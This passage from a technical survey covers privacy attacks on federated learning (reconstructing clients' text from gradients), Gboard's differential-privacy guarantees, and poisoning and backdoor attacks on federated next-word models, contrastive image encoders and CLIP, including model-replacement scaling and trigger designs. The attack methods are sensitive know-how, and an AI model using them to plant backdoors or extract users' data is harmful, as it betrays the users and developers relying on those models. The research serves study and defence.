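Petrov and colleagues also compared training losses. Most of their tests fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of reviews, and they repeated one test with next-word prediction. For 32 reviews, the overlap was 98.0 with the classification loss and 99.6 with the next-word loss. For 64 reviews, it was 2.8 and 2.3. The choice of loss has little effect on DAGER because it changes only $\partial L / \partial Q$, while the attack relies on *Z*. With next-word training, DAGER misses the last word of each sentence because that word serves only as a target, but the output layer may still reveal it.

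### Reading other clients' text

DAGER needs one client's update, which secure aggregation would hide. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, attack the average update instead, so the attacker can be an ordinary client. The attacker compares two successive global models to obtain the average update, then subtracts its own contribution.

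The attack gets a list of words from the input layer and assembles candidate sentences. It chooses each next word using the output layer's gradients, which record what the model computed from the preceding text. It then calculates the gradient each candidate would have produced and keeps the sentences that match the average gradient. Finally, it subtracts their gradients and starts again, since the remaining sentences are now easier to detect.

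Four clients trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, on 128 sentences with up to 2,048 tokens in total, well above the 768 at which DAGER would fail. The attack's first pass recovered 51 sentences exactly, and further passes brought the total to 100, with no false recoveries. Without the signal from the output layer, the attack recovered none. Next-word training does help the attacker here, because the model's output layer has a row for each word, which a sentiment classifier lacks.

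The attack works fully only on models with a particular arrangement of layers, and recovery falls towards zero as the average covers more text. The claim of perfect precision doesn't hold for long texts, since a third of the accepted sentences were wrong with sequences of up to 96 tokens. Shrikanth and colleagues report that DAGER recovered no sentence in any of their tests, even on small batches, but they tested different models from those in DAGER's own evaluation.

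Clipping did not affect the attack, but Gaussian noise stopped it at every level tested. Suliman and Leith found noise ineffective, but they recovered words from a single phone's update, which is easier than recovering exact sentences from averaged updates. A Gboard user who tried the client attack would have to work from an average over at least 6,500 phones, with noise added.

### How DP-FTRL clips and adds noise

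Ramaswamy and colleagues clipped their updates and added noise in 2020 but claimed no formal differential privacy guarantee. Such a guarantee required the server to pick phones uniformly at random from a known population, but availability is determined on each phone. If this assumption had held with a population of four million phones, ε would have been about 5.4.

DP-FTRL, which Gboard adopted next, doesn't need random selection. If the length of a phone's update Δ exceeds a limit *C*, the phone scales it down:

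$$\Delta' = \Delta \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|\Delta\|}\right)$$

With *C* = 5, for example, an update of length 20 shrinks to a quarter of its size, while one of length 3 is unchanged. The server then sums the clipped updates and adds random noise with standard deviation *zC* to each coordinate. Google used *z* = 7, so in this example the standard deviation is 35, seven times the length of the largest update a phone may send. The model can still learn because the sum contains thousands of updates that point in partly similar directions.

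DP-FTRL is distinctive in how it adds noise over many rounds. Each new model depends on the running total of all updates so far. DP-FTRL computes this total from subtotals for blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more rounds, each with its own noise. After round 6, it adds the subtotal for rounds 1 to 4 to the one for rounds 5 and 6, so the total contains two noise terms rather than the six that would come from adding fresh noise every round. Over 2,000 rounds, no total combines more than eleven subtotals, and each update is included in only about twelve.

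The guarantee then depends on how often a phone takes part and how many rounds pass between each time. A timer on the phone enforces a waiting period, which ranged from two to six days in Xu and colleagues' models.

### What the published guarantees cover

Google states its guarantees as ρ, from a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy, in which smaller values are again better. A model with a given ρ also satisfies the usual definition for any δ, with

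$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

The table gives ρ for some of Gboard's next-word models. The last column uses this formula with δ = 10⁻¹⁰, and a tighter conversion would give somewhat lower values.

| Model | Estimated phones | Rounds | Most rounds for one phone | ρ | ε at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.83 million | 530 | 8 | 1.86 | 15 |
| English (US) | 13 million | 2,800 | 7 | 1.31 | 12 |
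| German | 3.24 million | 930 | 4 | 0.48 | 7 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 million | 3,600 | 3 | 0.45 | 7 |
| English (US), with secure aggregation | 15 million | 1,360 | 2 | 0.25 | 5 |

For the models that re-rank candidate words, Xu and colleagues report ε directly, with values from 5.1 to 9.6. All of these are client-level guarantees, and they became stronger over time. Choquette-Choo, McMahan and colleagues (2022) note in *Multi-Epoch Matrix Factorization Mechanisms for Private Machine Learning* that Google's first model with a formal guarantee had ρ = 0.81. Its successor, for Spanish in Spain, had ρ = 0.35, mainly because phones waited longer between rounds. The private US English model was about as accurate as the non-private one it replaced, though users picked its suggestions slightly less often.

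In the talk *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, which has the same title as Google's blog post, Xu describes ε = 10 as reasonable and ε = 1 as strong. By that standard most of Gboard's guarantees are reasonable, but values of ε this high rule out little on their own. The canary results suggest that real leakage from a single phone is much lower than these guarantees allow, although they come from an earlier model and cover only one kind of leak.

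The noise doesn't protect users from the server, because the server adds it. Secure aggregation would hide individual updates from the server, but Xu and colleagues used it for only two of their models, US English and Spanish, because it slowed training noticeably. Users of the other models have to trust Google not to inspect individual updates as Suliman and Leith did.

*Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, July 2025), Google's own account, still describes a trusted server. By then, every Gboard language model trained on user data had a differential privacy guarantee, and Google had replaced all the older models without one. It had also moved to a newer noise method, BLT-DP-FTRL. The models now train on artificial chat messages written by large language models before any phone takes part. This pretraining gave next-word accuracy a relative 22.8% higher than pretraining on web text. The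 advantage was slight after training on phones, and Xu and Zhang still consider training on real typing critical.

Future systems may require less trust in the server. In *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023) expected a larger role for trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor whose code outsiders can verify. Google has since announced a more transparent way to collect statistics on new words (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025, *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*), but this system is separate from the one that trains the language models.

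### Poisoning the next word

A malicious phone can try to make everyone's keyboard suggest a particular word. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) tested this on Reddit posts, treating each author as a client. The attack aimed to make the model complete a phrase such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". They also ran the attack on a CIFAR-10 image classifier, to make it classify cars with a certain feature, such as a racing stripe, as birds.

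The attacker trains a backdoored model *X* from the current global model *G* and then exaggerates the difference before uploading it:

$$\tilde{L} = G + \gamma\,(X - G)$$

The factor γ offsets the dilution from averaging. If the server will multiply the attacker's change by 1/100, the attacker first multiplies it by 100. The honest updates largely cancel out once training has nearly converged, so the new global model is close to *X*. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement.

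| | CIFAR-10 images | Reddit text |
|---|---|---|
| Clients in total / per round | 100 / 10 | 83,293 / 100 |
| Backdoor accuracy after one malicious upload | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Share of malicious clients in a repeated attack | 1%, for high accuracy | 0.01%, for 50% on average |
| Share needed with data poisoning alone | 20% | 0.5% or 2.5% |
| In the rounds after one upload | drops, then rises again | no sudden drop, gradual decline |

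The paper gives two different figures for data poisoning on Reddit, 400 of 80,000 clients (0.5%) in one place and 2.5% in another. Model poisoning needed far fewer clients than either figure. Even a weak text backdoor, which completed "like driving" with "Jeep", remained effective for more than 20 rounds.

The text attack needed about a tenth as many appearances by malicious clients as the image attack. One malicious client in 100 takes part in about ten of every 100 rounds on CIFAR-10, while eight in 80,000 supply about one participant per 100 rounds on Reddit. The share of malicious clients is a hundred times smaller on Reddit, but this overstates how much easier the text attack is because it partly reflects the larger federation. Comparing appearances is still rough because the levels of success differ.

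Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that the text backdoor lasts because few honest updates disturb it. Word vectors make up 94% of the text model's weights, and an honest client changes only the vectors of words in its own text. If few people write about Astoria, few clients change its vector. In the image classifier, every client's training changes the shared weights. The attacker's control over the target word doesn't explain the difference, because a malicious client also controls the target in the image experiment, where it can label its own cars as birds.

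Control over the target matters more for an attacker who can't alter the software. In *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for these attacks, an attacker poisoning image data must add a trigger to the picture and replace the label. For next-word prediction, the attacker only inserts a sentence, because its last word is the target. Self-supervised training therefore removes a step from data poisoning, though these experiments don't show that it makes each poisoned example more effective.

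The canary tests on Gboard provide some evidence of what an attacker could achieve by typing alone, since a canary is in effect a harmless poisoned sentence. Sixteen devices, each holding 14 copies of a random phrase, made the model complete it despite clipping, noise and 20,000 participants per round. These devices joined training about 18,400 times in total, as often as roughly 1,800 ordinary phones, or 0.05% of the estimated population. A real attacker would probably need more, because other people type different things after the opening words of a useful slogan, whereas nobody else types the random phrase.

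Clipping should also weaken model replacement, which depends on an oversized update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that clipping and noise partly mitigated their attack but reduced the model's accuracy. In Xu and colleagues' published algorithm, however, the phone clips its own update and runs its own timer, so a phone with altered software could skip both. A server that sees each update can clip it again, but under secure aggregation the server can't see individual updates and would need some other proof that the phone had followed the algorithm.

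## Differential privacy for contrastive pretraining

Gboard's guarantees are client-level, but hospitals that pretrain an image encoder together would usually choose record-level privacy. The standard method for record-level privacy, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), assumes that every record has its own loss, which isn't true of contrastive losses.

### Why DP-SGD needs a separate loss for each record

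In each training step, DP-SGD computes the gradient of each record's loss, clips it to a maximum length *C*, and adds random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients. The noise must be proportional to the sum's sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change the sum.

Suppose a batch has 256 records and the clipping norm *C* is 1. In a classifier, each record normally affects only its own loss, so replacing a record swaps one clipped gradient for another. This changes the sum of the gradients by up to 2, which happens when the two point in opposite directions. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) gives the same worst case for a replaced record. In a contrastive loss, each record also serves as a negative for the other 255. Replacing it can change all 256 gradients by up to 2 each, so the sensitivity can be as high as 512.

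The same privacy guarantee then requires 256 times as much noise, while the useful signal is no larger than before. A sum of 256 vectors of length 1 can't be longer than 256, but the noise has a standard deviation of several hundred in each of a ResNet-18's about 11 million coordinates.

In practice, replacing one of 255 negatives barely changes most gradients. But differential privacy has to hold in the worst case, and clipping limits only each gradient's norm, not how much the gradient changes when a negative is replaced.

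Developers usually reduce the effect of the noise by using larger batches. When each example has its own loss, the noise in the summed gradient stays the same as the batch grows, so the noise in the average shrinks. With a contrastive loss, the sensitivity grows with the batch and the noise must grow with it, so the noise in the average hardly changes.

A developer could also clip the whole batch's gradient, as a single vector, to norm 1. The sensitivity is then only 2, but the signal's norm can't exceed 1, however many images the batch contains.

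### Clipping pairs of images

Kong, Muñoz Medina and Ribero (2023), in *Differentially Private Optimization for Non-Decomposable Objective Functions*, proposed Logit-DP, which keeps the contrastive loss but clips smaller pieces of its gradient. The gradient is a weighted sum over pairs of images:

$$\nabla L = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_{ij}\, \nabla s_{ij}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between one view of image *i* and the other view of image *j*, and $a_{ij}$ measures how strongly image *i*'s loss depends on $s_{ij}$. Logit-DP clips each gradient $\nabla s_{ij}$ to a length *c* before adding the gradients up.

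This helps because similarities lie between −1 and 1, so no single negative can dominate the loss. In a batch of 256, a negative accounts for at most 2.8% of the sum in another image's loss. Adding an image therefore changes each of the other terms only slightly. Kong and colleagues prove that for a batch of *n* images the sensitivity is at most

$$2c\left(1 + \frac{(n-2)\,e^2}{e^2 + n - 1}\right)$$

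This bound is 16.3*c* for a batch of 256 and stays below 16.8*c* for any batch size. Clipping each image's whole term to 2*c*, the most it can reach under Logit-DP, would give a bound of about 1,000*c* for a batch of 256.

The formula leaves out the temperature τ, which is below 1 in most contrastive models. Repeating the derivation with τ for a batch of 256 gives a bound of about 183*c* at τ = 0.5 and 5,100*c* at τ = 0.1, so the method loses much of its advantage at low temperatures.

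Kong and colleagues trained encoders on CIFAR-10 with ε = 5 and classified test images by their nearest neighbours. With ResNet-18, Logit-DP was 20.2% accurate, compared with 16.9% for clipping the whole batch and 27.8% for training without privacy. With a much smaller network, both private methods scored about 17%, and non-private training scored 21.2%.

They describe this performance as close to that of a non-private model, but their non-private models were very weak. The ResNet-18 models trained for only two passes over the data. Random guessing would score 10%, and Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Contrastive Learning via Bounding Group-level Contribution*, got 24.5% from an untrained ResNet-18 on a similar nearest-neighbour test. The details of the two tests may differ, but the small gap between the private and non-private models is weak evidence that Logit-DP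 can train a useful encoder.

Logit-DP is also slow, because a batch of 256 images has 65,536 pairs. Li and colleagues needed 60 hours to train with it on CIFAR-10, compared with less than one hour for DP-SGD.

### Comparing images within small groups

Li and colleagues' own method, DP-GCL, changes the loss as well as the clipping. It randomly divides each batch into groups, compares images only within their group, and clips each group's gradient separately. If 256 images form 16 groups and *C* is 1, adding an image changes only one group's gradient, so the sensitivity is at most 2. The norm of the summed gradient can reach 16, whereas clipping the whole batch's gradient would limit it to 1 with the same amount of noise.

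The drawback is that each image has fewer negatives. Without privacy, larger groups generally produced better encoders, but with noise, groups of about 4 to 16 images worked best. DP-GCL partly makes up for the missing negatives by adding an altered copy of each remaining one. The copies stay in the same group, so they don't increase the sensitivity.

The table shows the accuracy of a linear classifier on top of each encoder. The private encoders have ε = 10. EuroSAT contains satellite images, and Camelyon contains images of tissue, some of it cancerous.

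| Training method | CIFAR-10 | EuroSAT | Camelyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 30.6% | 50.5% | 69.7% |
| DP-SGD, clipping each image's term | 33.6% | 50.1% | 68.8% |
| Logit-DP | 32.1% | 51.4% | 65.7% |
| DP-CLIP, clipping the whole batch | 35.1% | 52.3% | 73.5% |
| DP-GCL | 42.3% | 59.1% | 78.4% |
| Contrastive training without privacy | 60.3% | 88.4% | 83.6% |

The older methods were often little better than no training, and sometimes worse. DP-GCL recovered about two-fifths of the benefit of non-private training on CIFAR-10 and under a quarter on EuroSAT. With ε = 1, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 37.6%. Li and colleagues used the same training settings for every method, so separate tuning might have helped the older ones. They also used a temperature of 0.5, which puts Logit-DP at a disadvantage if its noise accounts for the temperature correctly.

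DP-GCL did better when it started from a public encoder that had already learned to match images with text. Li and colleagues trained this encoder further on photographs of pedestrians with written descriptions, then tested whether the correct description of a photograph was among the model's top ten. Before the further training, the encoder succeeded 15.5% of the time. Private training with ε = 10 raised this to 65.9%, while none of the older private methods exceeded 18.5%. Training without privacy reached 87.9%.

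They also ran a membership inference attack on models trained on four sets of images and text. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack identified between 10% and 65% of members without privacy protection, and at most 2.6% when ε was 10. An ε of 10 guarantees almost no protection at that false-positive rate, so the noise protected members from this attack far better than guaranteed. The noise doesn't prevent attribute inference, which is the problem Talos addresses.

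### Using masked images instead

Another solution is to choose a self-supervised loss that treats every image separately. BYOL has no negatives, but the batch normalisation in its usual networks still links the images in a batch. Other kinds of normalisation avoid this, but Yu, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) found in *ViP* that BYOL's slow-moving target network could make training unstable, which is a problem for private training. They chose a masked autoencoder instead, whose loss for an image depends only on that image's pixels. DP-SGD then works without changes to the loss, and replacing one record in the example above changes the sum by at most 2.

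ViP first learned basic visual features from about a million computer-generated textures, which used none of the privacy budget because they contain no private information. It then trained with DP-SGD on 233 million images from the internet, with ε = 8 and batches of 98,304 images. A linear classifier on the finished encoder was 55.7% accurate on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The best earlier private model, which used labels, reached 49.0%.

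Much of ViP's accuracy came from training on the textures, since the encoder already scored 49.8% before it was trained on any real images. The table shows how the result depended on the amount of private data and the batch size, with ε fixed at 8.

| Private images | Batch size | ImageNet accuracy | Change from textures alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 98,304 | 52.6% | +2.8 points |
| 23 million | 98,304 | 53.7% | +3.9 points |
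| 233 million | 98,304 | 55.7% | +5.9 points |
| 233 million | 32,768 | 53.0% | +3.2 points |
| 233 million | 8,192 | 43.9% | −5.9 points |

More data helps partly because each image appears in a smaller share of the batches, so the same privacy guarantee needs less noise. With batches of 8,192, the encoder was worse after private training than after training on the textures alone.

In *Differentially Private Representation Learning via Image Captioning*, Sander, Yu and colleagues (2024) measured more directly how much privacy reduces accuracy, by training with and without it on the same images. On a deduplicated version of the dataset, ViP scored 56.5% and a masked autoencoder trained without privacy scored 62.5%. Their model, DP-Cap, is trained to caption each image, which also gives every record a separate loss. It scored 63.4% with ε = 8, and a larger version scored 65.8%. Without privacy,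 the captioning model scored 77.5%, so captioning produced a better private encoder even though privacy reduced its accuracy more.

The gap between private and non-private training was 6 percentage points for ViP on ImageNet and 18 for DP-GCL on CIFAR-10. However, ViP had thousands of times as much data and had already been pretrained on the textures, so its smaller gap doesn't show that masked training is the better choice for a small federation. Li and colleagues did not include a masked autoencoder in their comparison. DP-Cap's accuracy depended heavily on the amount of data. With ten labelled examples per class, it was 31.8% accurate on ImageNet after training on 233 million images, but 8.1% after training on 2.3 million.

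### Protecting images or whole clients

In a federation, each client could run Logit-DP, DP-GCL or private masked training on its own images and upload only the noisy result. The sensitivity calculation would stay the same if each client compared its images only with each other. Because the client adds the noise, the guarantee would hold against the server too. MoCo would need a different calculation, because each image's embedding stays in the queue and affects later batches.

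Each hospital could also choose its own ε. *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) recommends this because institutions may be subject to different laws. But every hospital would have to add enough noise to hide a record among its own scans, and few hospitals could fill batches as large as ViP's.

Client-level privacy avoids the problem with contrastive losses. *Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Geyer, Klein and Nabi, 2017) described a version in which each client trains as usual and the server clips the client's whole update before adding noise. With a clipping limit of 1, adding a client changes the sum of updates by at most 1, whether that client used a contrastive loss, a masked autoencoder or labels. Images may affect each other's gradients in any way during local training, because all their effects end up in one clipped update. In this sense,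 each client acts like one of DP-GCL's groups.

The disadvantage is that the average is noisier when there are few clients. If the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.0001 with 10,000 phones but 0.1 with ten hospitals. Geyer and colleagues measured the effect on classifiers of handwritten digits, with ε = 8 and 600 images per client.

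| Clients | Accuracy | Rounds before the privacy budget ran out |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | 11 |
| 1,000 | 92% | 54 |
| 10,000 | 96% | 412 |
| 100, without privacy | 97% | no limit |

The larger federations reused the same images, so the improvement came from having more clients rather than more varied data. These are old results for an easy supervised task, and performance would probably degrade more for a contrastive encoder because it usually needs much longer training.

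Client-level privacy can work for both image encoders and keyboard models if enough people take part. Xu, Collins and colleagues (2022) report in *Learning to Generate Image Embeddings with User-level Differential Privacy* that ε can be below 4 with at most a 5% loss of utility if millions of users can participate. However, they trained the encoders with labels and simulated the clients in a data centre.

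Nobody appears to have published a test of Logit-DP, DP-GCL or ViP's method in federated self-supervised training. The closest work is *FedSC* (2024), in which clients share matrices of correlations between embedding features so they can contrast their images with those of other clients. Sharing these matrices leaks additional information, so FedSC adds differentially private noise to them. The noise limits this leakage, but the model updates need separate protection.

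## Poisoning unlabelled data without controlling the training

An attacker can also try to change what a federated encoder learns. In data poisoning, the attacker only adds altered images to honest clients' training data, and the clients then train as the protocol requires.

In supervised training, such an attacker usually relies on false labels. The attacker pastes a small patch, the trigger, onto pictures of many kinds and labels them all "truck". The classifier learns to associate the patch with "truck" because nothing else in those pictures predicts the label. In an unlabelled training set, the attacker controls only the pixels. Somebody else later trains the downstream classifier, usually on clean images, to map the encoder's embeddings to labels.

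### Tying a trigger to a class without labels

*Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar et al., 2021) solved this problem by putting the trigger only on pictures of the target class. Suppose that class is Rottweilers. Two views of a poisoned picture may both show the patch along with part of the dog, and training pulls the two views together. The patch looks almost the same in both, so recognising it is an easy way to match them. Because the patch appears only with Rottweilers, the encoder comes to treat it as one of their features. A picture of a cat with the patch then gets an embedding close to those of Rottweilers, and a downstream classifier trained without the patch labels it a Rottweiler.

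Saha and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet with about 130,000 training images. They pasted a trigger patch at random positions on about 650 images, half of the target class and 0.5% of the training set. After training the encoder, they trained a downstream classifier on a few clean labelled images and pasted the trigger onto all 5,000 test images. The table shows how many of the 4,950 test images from other classes the classifier assigned to the target class, averaged over ten combinations of class and trigger. With clean encoders, the trigger caused 13 to 49 such errors.

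| Training method | Errors in favour of the target class | Share of other classes' pictures |
|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 1,442 | 29% |
| MSF (an extension of BYOL) | 830 | 17% |
| MoCo v2 | 461 | 9% |
| Masked autoencoder | 82 | 2% |
| RotNet (predicts how far an image was rotated) | 63 | 1% |
| Jigsaw (predicts the order of shuffled pieces) | 58 | 1% |

Results for individual targets varied widely around the averages. With BYOL, the number of errors ranged from 289 when the target was a vacuum cleaner to 3,682, or 74%, when it was a gas mask. Accuracy on clean pictures did not fall.

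The attack worked on the three methods that pull views together and hardly at all on the other three, which supports the proposed mechanism. The result for the masked autoencoder is less clear, because Saha and colleagues fine-tuned that whole network on clean labelled images but trained only a linear layer on top of the others. Fine-tuning may have removed part of the backdoor. Still, the attacker's control over the hidden patches seems to have achieved little, perhaps because a model can learn to fill in a missing piece of the trigger without associating it with dogs.

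The attack also needs a substantial amount of poisoned data. When Saha and colleagues poisoned the entire target class, about 1% of the data, MoCo v2 made 1,683 errors. At 0.05%, or about 65 images, the encoder behaved almost like a clean one. They also removed the backdoor by training a new encoder to imitate the poisoned one on clean unlabelled images. Doing this with a quarter of the original dataset reduced the errors from 1,683 to 38 but lowered accuracy on clean images from 50.1% to 44.6%.

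### Why random cropping makes the attack unreliable

A random crop often cuts off the patch. If each crop has a 40% chance of including it, the patch appears in both views 16% of the time, in only one view 48% of the time, and in neither 36% of the time.

Saha and colleagues tested whether a patch that appears in only one of the two views contributes to the backdoor. When they changed the training procedure so that the patch could never appear in both views, MoCo v2's errors fell from 461 to 52. The backdoor therefore seems to depend on the patch appearing in both views, so cropping makes most of the poisoned data ineffective.

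In *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2022) confirmed that the patch's position matters. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training data poisoned, patches at random positions gave attack success rates of 33% to 53%. Patches in a fixed corner, which crops miss more often, gave about 11%, compared with 10% for guessing.

Their own attack, CTRL, replaces the patch with a faint colour pattern that covers the whole picture, so almost any crop contains it. People can't see the pattern. As in the earlier attack, the poisoned pictures all come from the target class. The table shows the range of success rates over SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam (a relative of BYOL) with 1% of the data poisoned.

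| Dataset | Patch at a random position | CTRL |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 33–53% | 62–85% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4–6% | 42–84% |
| ImageNet-100 | 6–10% | 20–39% |

CTRL is clearly stronger on the two CIFAR datasets. On ImageNet-100, the comparison may understate how well the patch works, because Li and colleagues shrank the images to 64×64 pixels and describe patches of about 5×5. Saha and colleagues used 50×50 patches and got 29% with BYOL and half as much poison.

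Poisoning 1% of the data means altering 500 pictures in either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, but that is a tenth of the target class in CIFAR-10 and all of it in CIFAR-100. Few real attackers could alter every picture of a class. Lowering the rate to 0.1% on CIFAR-10 reduced CTRL's success rate with SimCLR from 85% to about 24%.

Li and colleagues' main result, a success rate of at least 99% on CIFAR-10, depends on making the trigger much stronger at test time than in the training data. When the two strengths are equal, they report 36% in one experiment and 67% in another that appears to have the same settings. An attacker who controls the input could realistically use a stronger trigger at test time, but people are more likely to notice it.

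The damage extends to tasks the attacker didn't target. When Li and colleagues poisoned an encoder trained on CIFAR-100 and built a CIFAR-10 classifier on it, the trigger reduced accuracy from 55.7% to 20.5%. A fairly simple defence, adding strong random noise to the training images, cut CTRL's success rate to 16% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 percentage points. Weaker noise had little effect, however, and a defender wouldn't know how much to add. CTRL remains a standard test for newer defences, such as the one in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025).

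Attackers can also exploit cropping. *PoisonedEncoder* (2022) combines one particular picture with pictures of the target class, so that different crops of the combined image can show either. The attack aims to make the classifier mislabel that one picture and doesn't create a general trigger. *CorruptEncoder* (2022) designs its poisoned images around random cropping to plant a backdoor.

### How the trigger and the class become entangled

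Li and colleagues explain CTRL with a simple model. They assume that the embedding of a poisoned picture $x_*$ is a mixture of the embedding of the clean picture *x* and that of the trigger *r*:

$$f(x_*) = (1-\alpha) f(x) + \alpha f(r)$$

The weight α is larger for a stronger trigger. If a plus sign marks the other view, the similarity between two views of the poisoned picture is

$$f(x_*) \cdot f(x_*^+) = (1-\alpha)^2 f(x) \cdot f(x^+) + \alpha^2 f(r) \cdot f(r^+) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\big[f(x) \cdot f(r^+) + f(r) \cdot f(x^+)\big]$$

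Training pushes this similarity towards 1. With α = 0.5, perfect matches between the two views of the clean content and between the two views of the trigger contribute 0.25 each. The other 0.5 can come only from the term in square brackets, which measures how similar the trigger is to the content. Training therefore has to move the trigger's embedding towards the target class.

This argument nearly assumes its conclusion. A mixture of two different vectors of length 1 is always shorter than 1, so requiring every embedding to have length 1 already forces the trigger and the content to coincide. Real contrastive losses instead rescale embeddings to length 1 before comparing them, so two views can match perfectly even if the trigger and the content have nothing in common.

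The measurements by Li and colleagues are better evidence. As they made the trigger stronger, the share of target-class images among the nearest neighbours of triggered images rose from 0 to 100% and then fell back to 0. The attack's success rate followed a similar curve, whereas in supervised training it rose to about 100% and stayed there. A trigger that is too strong hides the image content that a contrastive encoder must associate with it for the attack to work.

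### A fairer comparison with supervised learning

Li and colleagues conclude that self-supervised and supervised models are about equally vulnerable. In their supervised test, the same kind of trigger reached 100% on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data poisoned, compared with 62% to 85% for the contrastive encoders. But the supervised attack used pictures from all classes, so it also benefited from false labels.

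Most of the same researchers made a closer comparison a year later (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023, *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*). They again poisoned 1% of the data and adjusted the length of training so that supervised and contrastive models had similar accuracy on clean data. Like the contrastive attack, two of the three supervised attacks used only correctly labelled pictures of the target class. The table shows attack success rates.

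| Dataset | Supervised, correct labels | Supervised, false labels | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32% and 67% | 99% | 62–98% |
| CIFAR-100 | 84% and 100% | 96% | 83–98% |
| ImageNet-100 | 84% and 98% | 98% | 42–48% |

On CIFAR-10, attacks on supervised training were more successful than the contrastive attack only when the attacker could falsify labels. With correct labels, the contrastive attack did about as well or better. On ImageNet-100, the more realistic dataset, attacks on supervised training were about twice as successful as the contrastive attack even with correct labels. Training without labels therefore makes a backdoor harder to plant on ImageNet-100, but doesn't prevent it.

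Backdoors also form differently in supervised and contrastive training. In supervised training, the loss on poisoned pictures fell much faster than the loss on clean ones, in some cases to nearly zero within a few epochs, because the trigger is easier to learn than the appearance of a truck. In contrastive training, both losses fell at a similar pace, because the encoder has to learn the trigger together with the ordinary content that connects the poisoned pictures to the target class.

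The embeddings show the same difference. A supervised model gave poisoned pictures the output the attacker wanted but kept them in a separate cluster from clean pictures of the target class. The two groups overlapped in the contrastive encoders. For MoCo on CIFAR-100, about 31% of the nearest neighbours of a clean target-class picture were poisoned pictures, and roughly the same share were clean pictures of that class.

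This makes the poison hard to filter out. Li and colleagues tried a defence that flags the training pictures whose loss falls fastest. When it flagged 1% of the data, it found 92.8% of the poisoned pictures in the supervised case but only 2.4% in the contrastive case, where picking at random would have found 1%. Removing neurons that are inactive on clean pictures eliminated the supervised backdoor with an acceptable loss of clean accuracy, but in the contrastive encoders clean accuracy fell along with the attack's success rate.

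### Captions as labels

When a model is trained on pictures with captions, the captions are close to labels, and anyone who posts a picture online can also write its caption. CLIP, for example, trains an image encoder and a text encoder together. It pulls the embedding of each picture towards that of its caption and away from those of other captions.

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) trained CLIP models on three million captioned pictures from the internet. In the simplest attack, Carlini and Terzis chose one photograph and added copies of it with captions about an unrelated object, such as a basketball. Three such pairs, or 0.0001% of the data, made the model classify the photograph as that object 40% of the time, out of 1,000 possible classes. On a dataset of 15 million pictures, 15 pairs succeeded 20% of the time.

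They also planted a backdoor by putting a small patch on many different pictures and giving them captions about the target class. With 300 of these picture-caption pairs, or 0.01% of the data, the success rate was 50%. In the poisoned model, two pictures with the patch had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for two ordinary pictures.

The attacker still has less control than with a real label. Training could lower the loss by moving the caption's embedding towards the picture's, which would leave the image encoder unharmed. Carlini and Terzis used varied captions to make this less likely, because changing the embedding of one picture is easier than changing those of many different sentences.

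They emphasise that their attacks need orders of magnitude less poison than supervised ones with correct labels, which typically require about 1% of the data. For the backdoor, much of that difference comes from the size of the dataset. Their backdoor poisons 0.01% of the data, a fiftieth of Saha and colleagues' 0.5%, but it uses about half as many poisoned pictures, 300 compared with 650. The number may well matter more than the rate. With 300 poisoned pairs, triggered pictures had equally similar embeddings whether the dataset contained 50,000 pairs or three million. With 75 poisoned pairs, the effect weakened once the dataset exceeded a million pairs.

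These results matter for a federation that trains on captioned data, such as hospital scans with written reports, but they may overstate the risk to downstream classifiers. The 50% success rate applies to a model that classifies pictures by comparing them with short descriptions. Carlini and Terzis found that a classifier trained on the embeddings could escape the backdoor even when the comparison method did not. Researchers still take the threat seriously. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) makes the same assumptions about the attacker, and *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) also assumes an attacker who can only add poisoned pairs.

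### Making the whole encoder worse

Some attackers only want to make the encoder useless, not to plant a backdoor. People who publish photographs, for example, may do this to stop companies from training on them. Earlier methods added faint noise to each picture, in a pattern that indicated the picture's class. A classifier learned to rely on the noise instead of the picture's content, so it failed on new pictures without noise.

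He, Zha and Katabi (2022), in *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*, found that noise marking an image's class did little harm to contrastive encoders. One method reduced a supervised model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 8.7%, worse than guessing, while a classifier on a SimCLR encoder still reached 81.5%. Contrastive training does not involve predicting the class, so the noise gives it no shortcut.

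They then designed noise for the contrastive loss. The noise makes the two views of a picture easy to match, so the encoder reaches a low loss without learning much about the content. When every training picture was altered, SimCLR's accuracy fell from 91.8% to 44.9%. MoCo and BYOL were somewhat more robust, at 55.1% and 56.9%.

The attack loses its effect when some of the images are clean. The table compares an encoder trained on the mixed data with one trained on the clean part alone.

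| Share of pictures altered | All pictures | Clean pictures only |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 44.9% | – |
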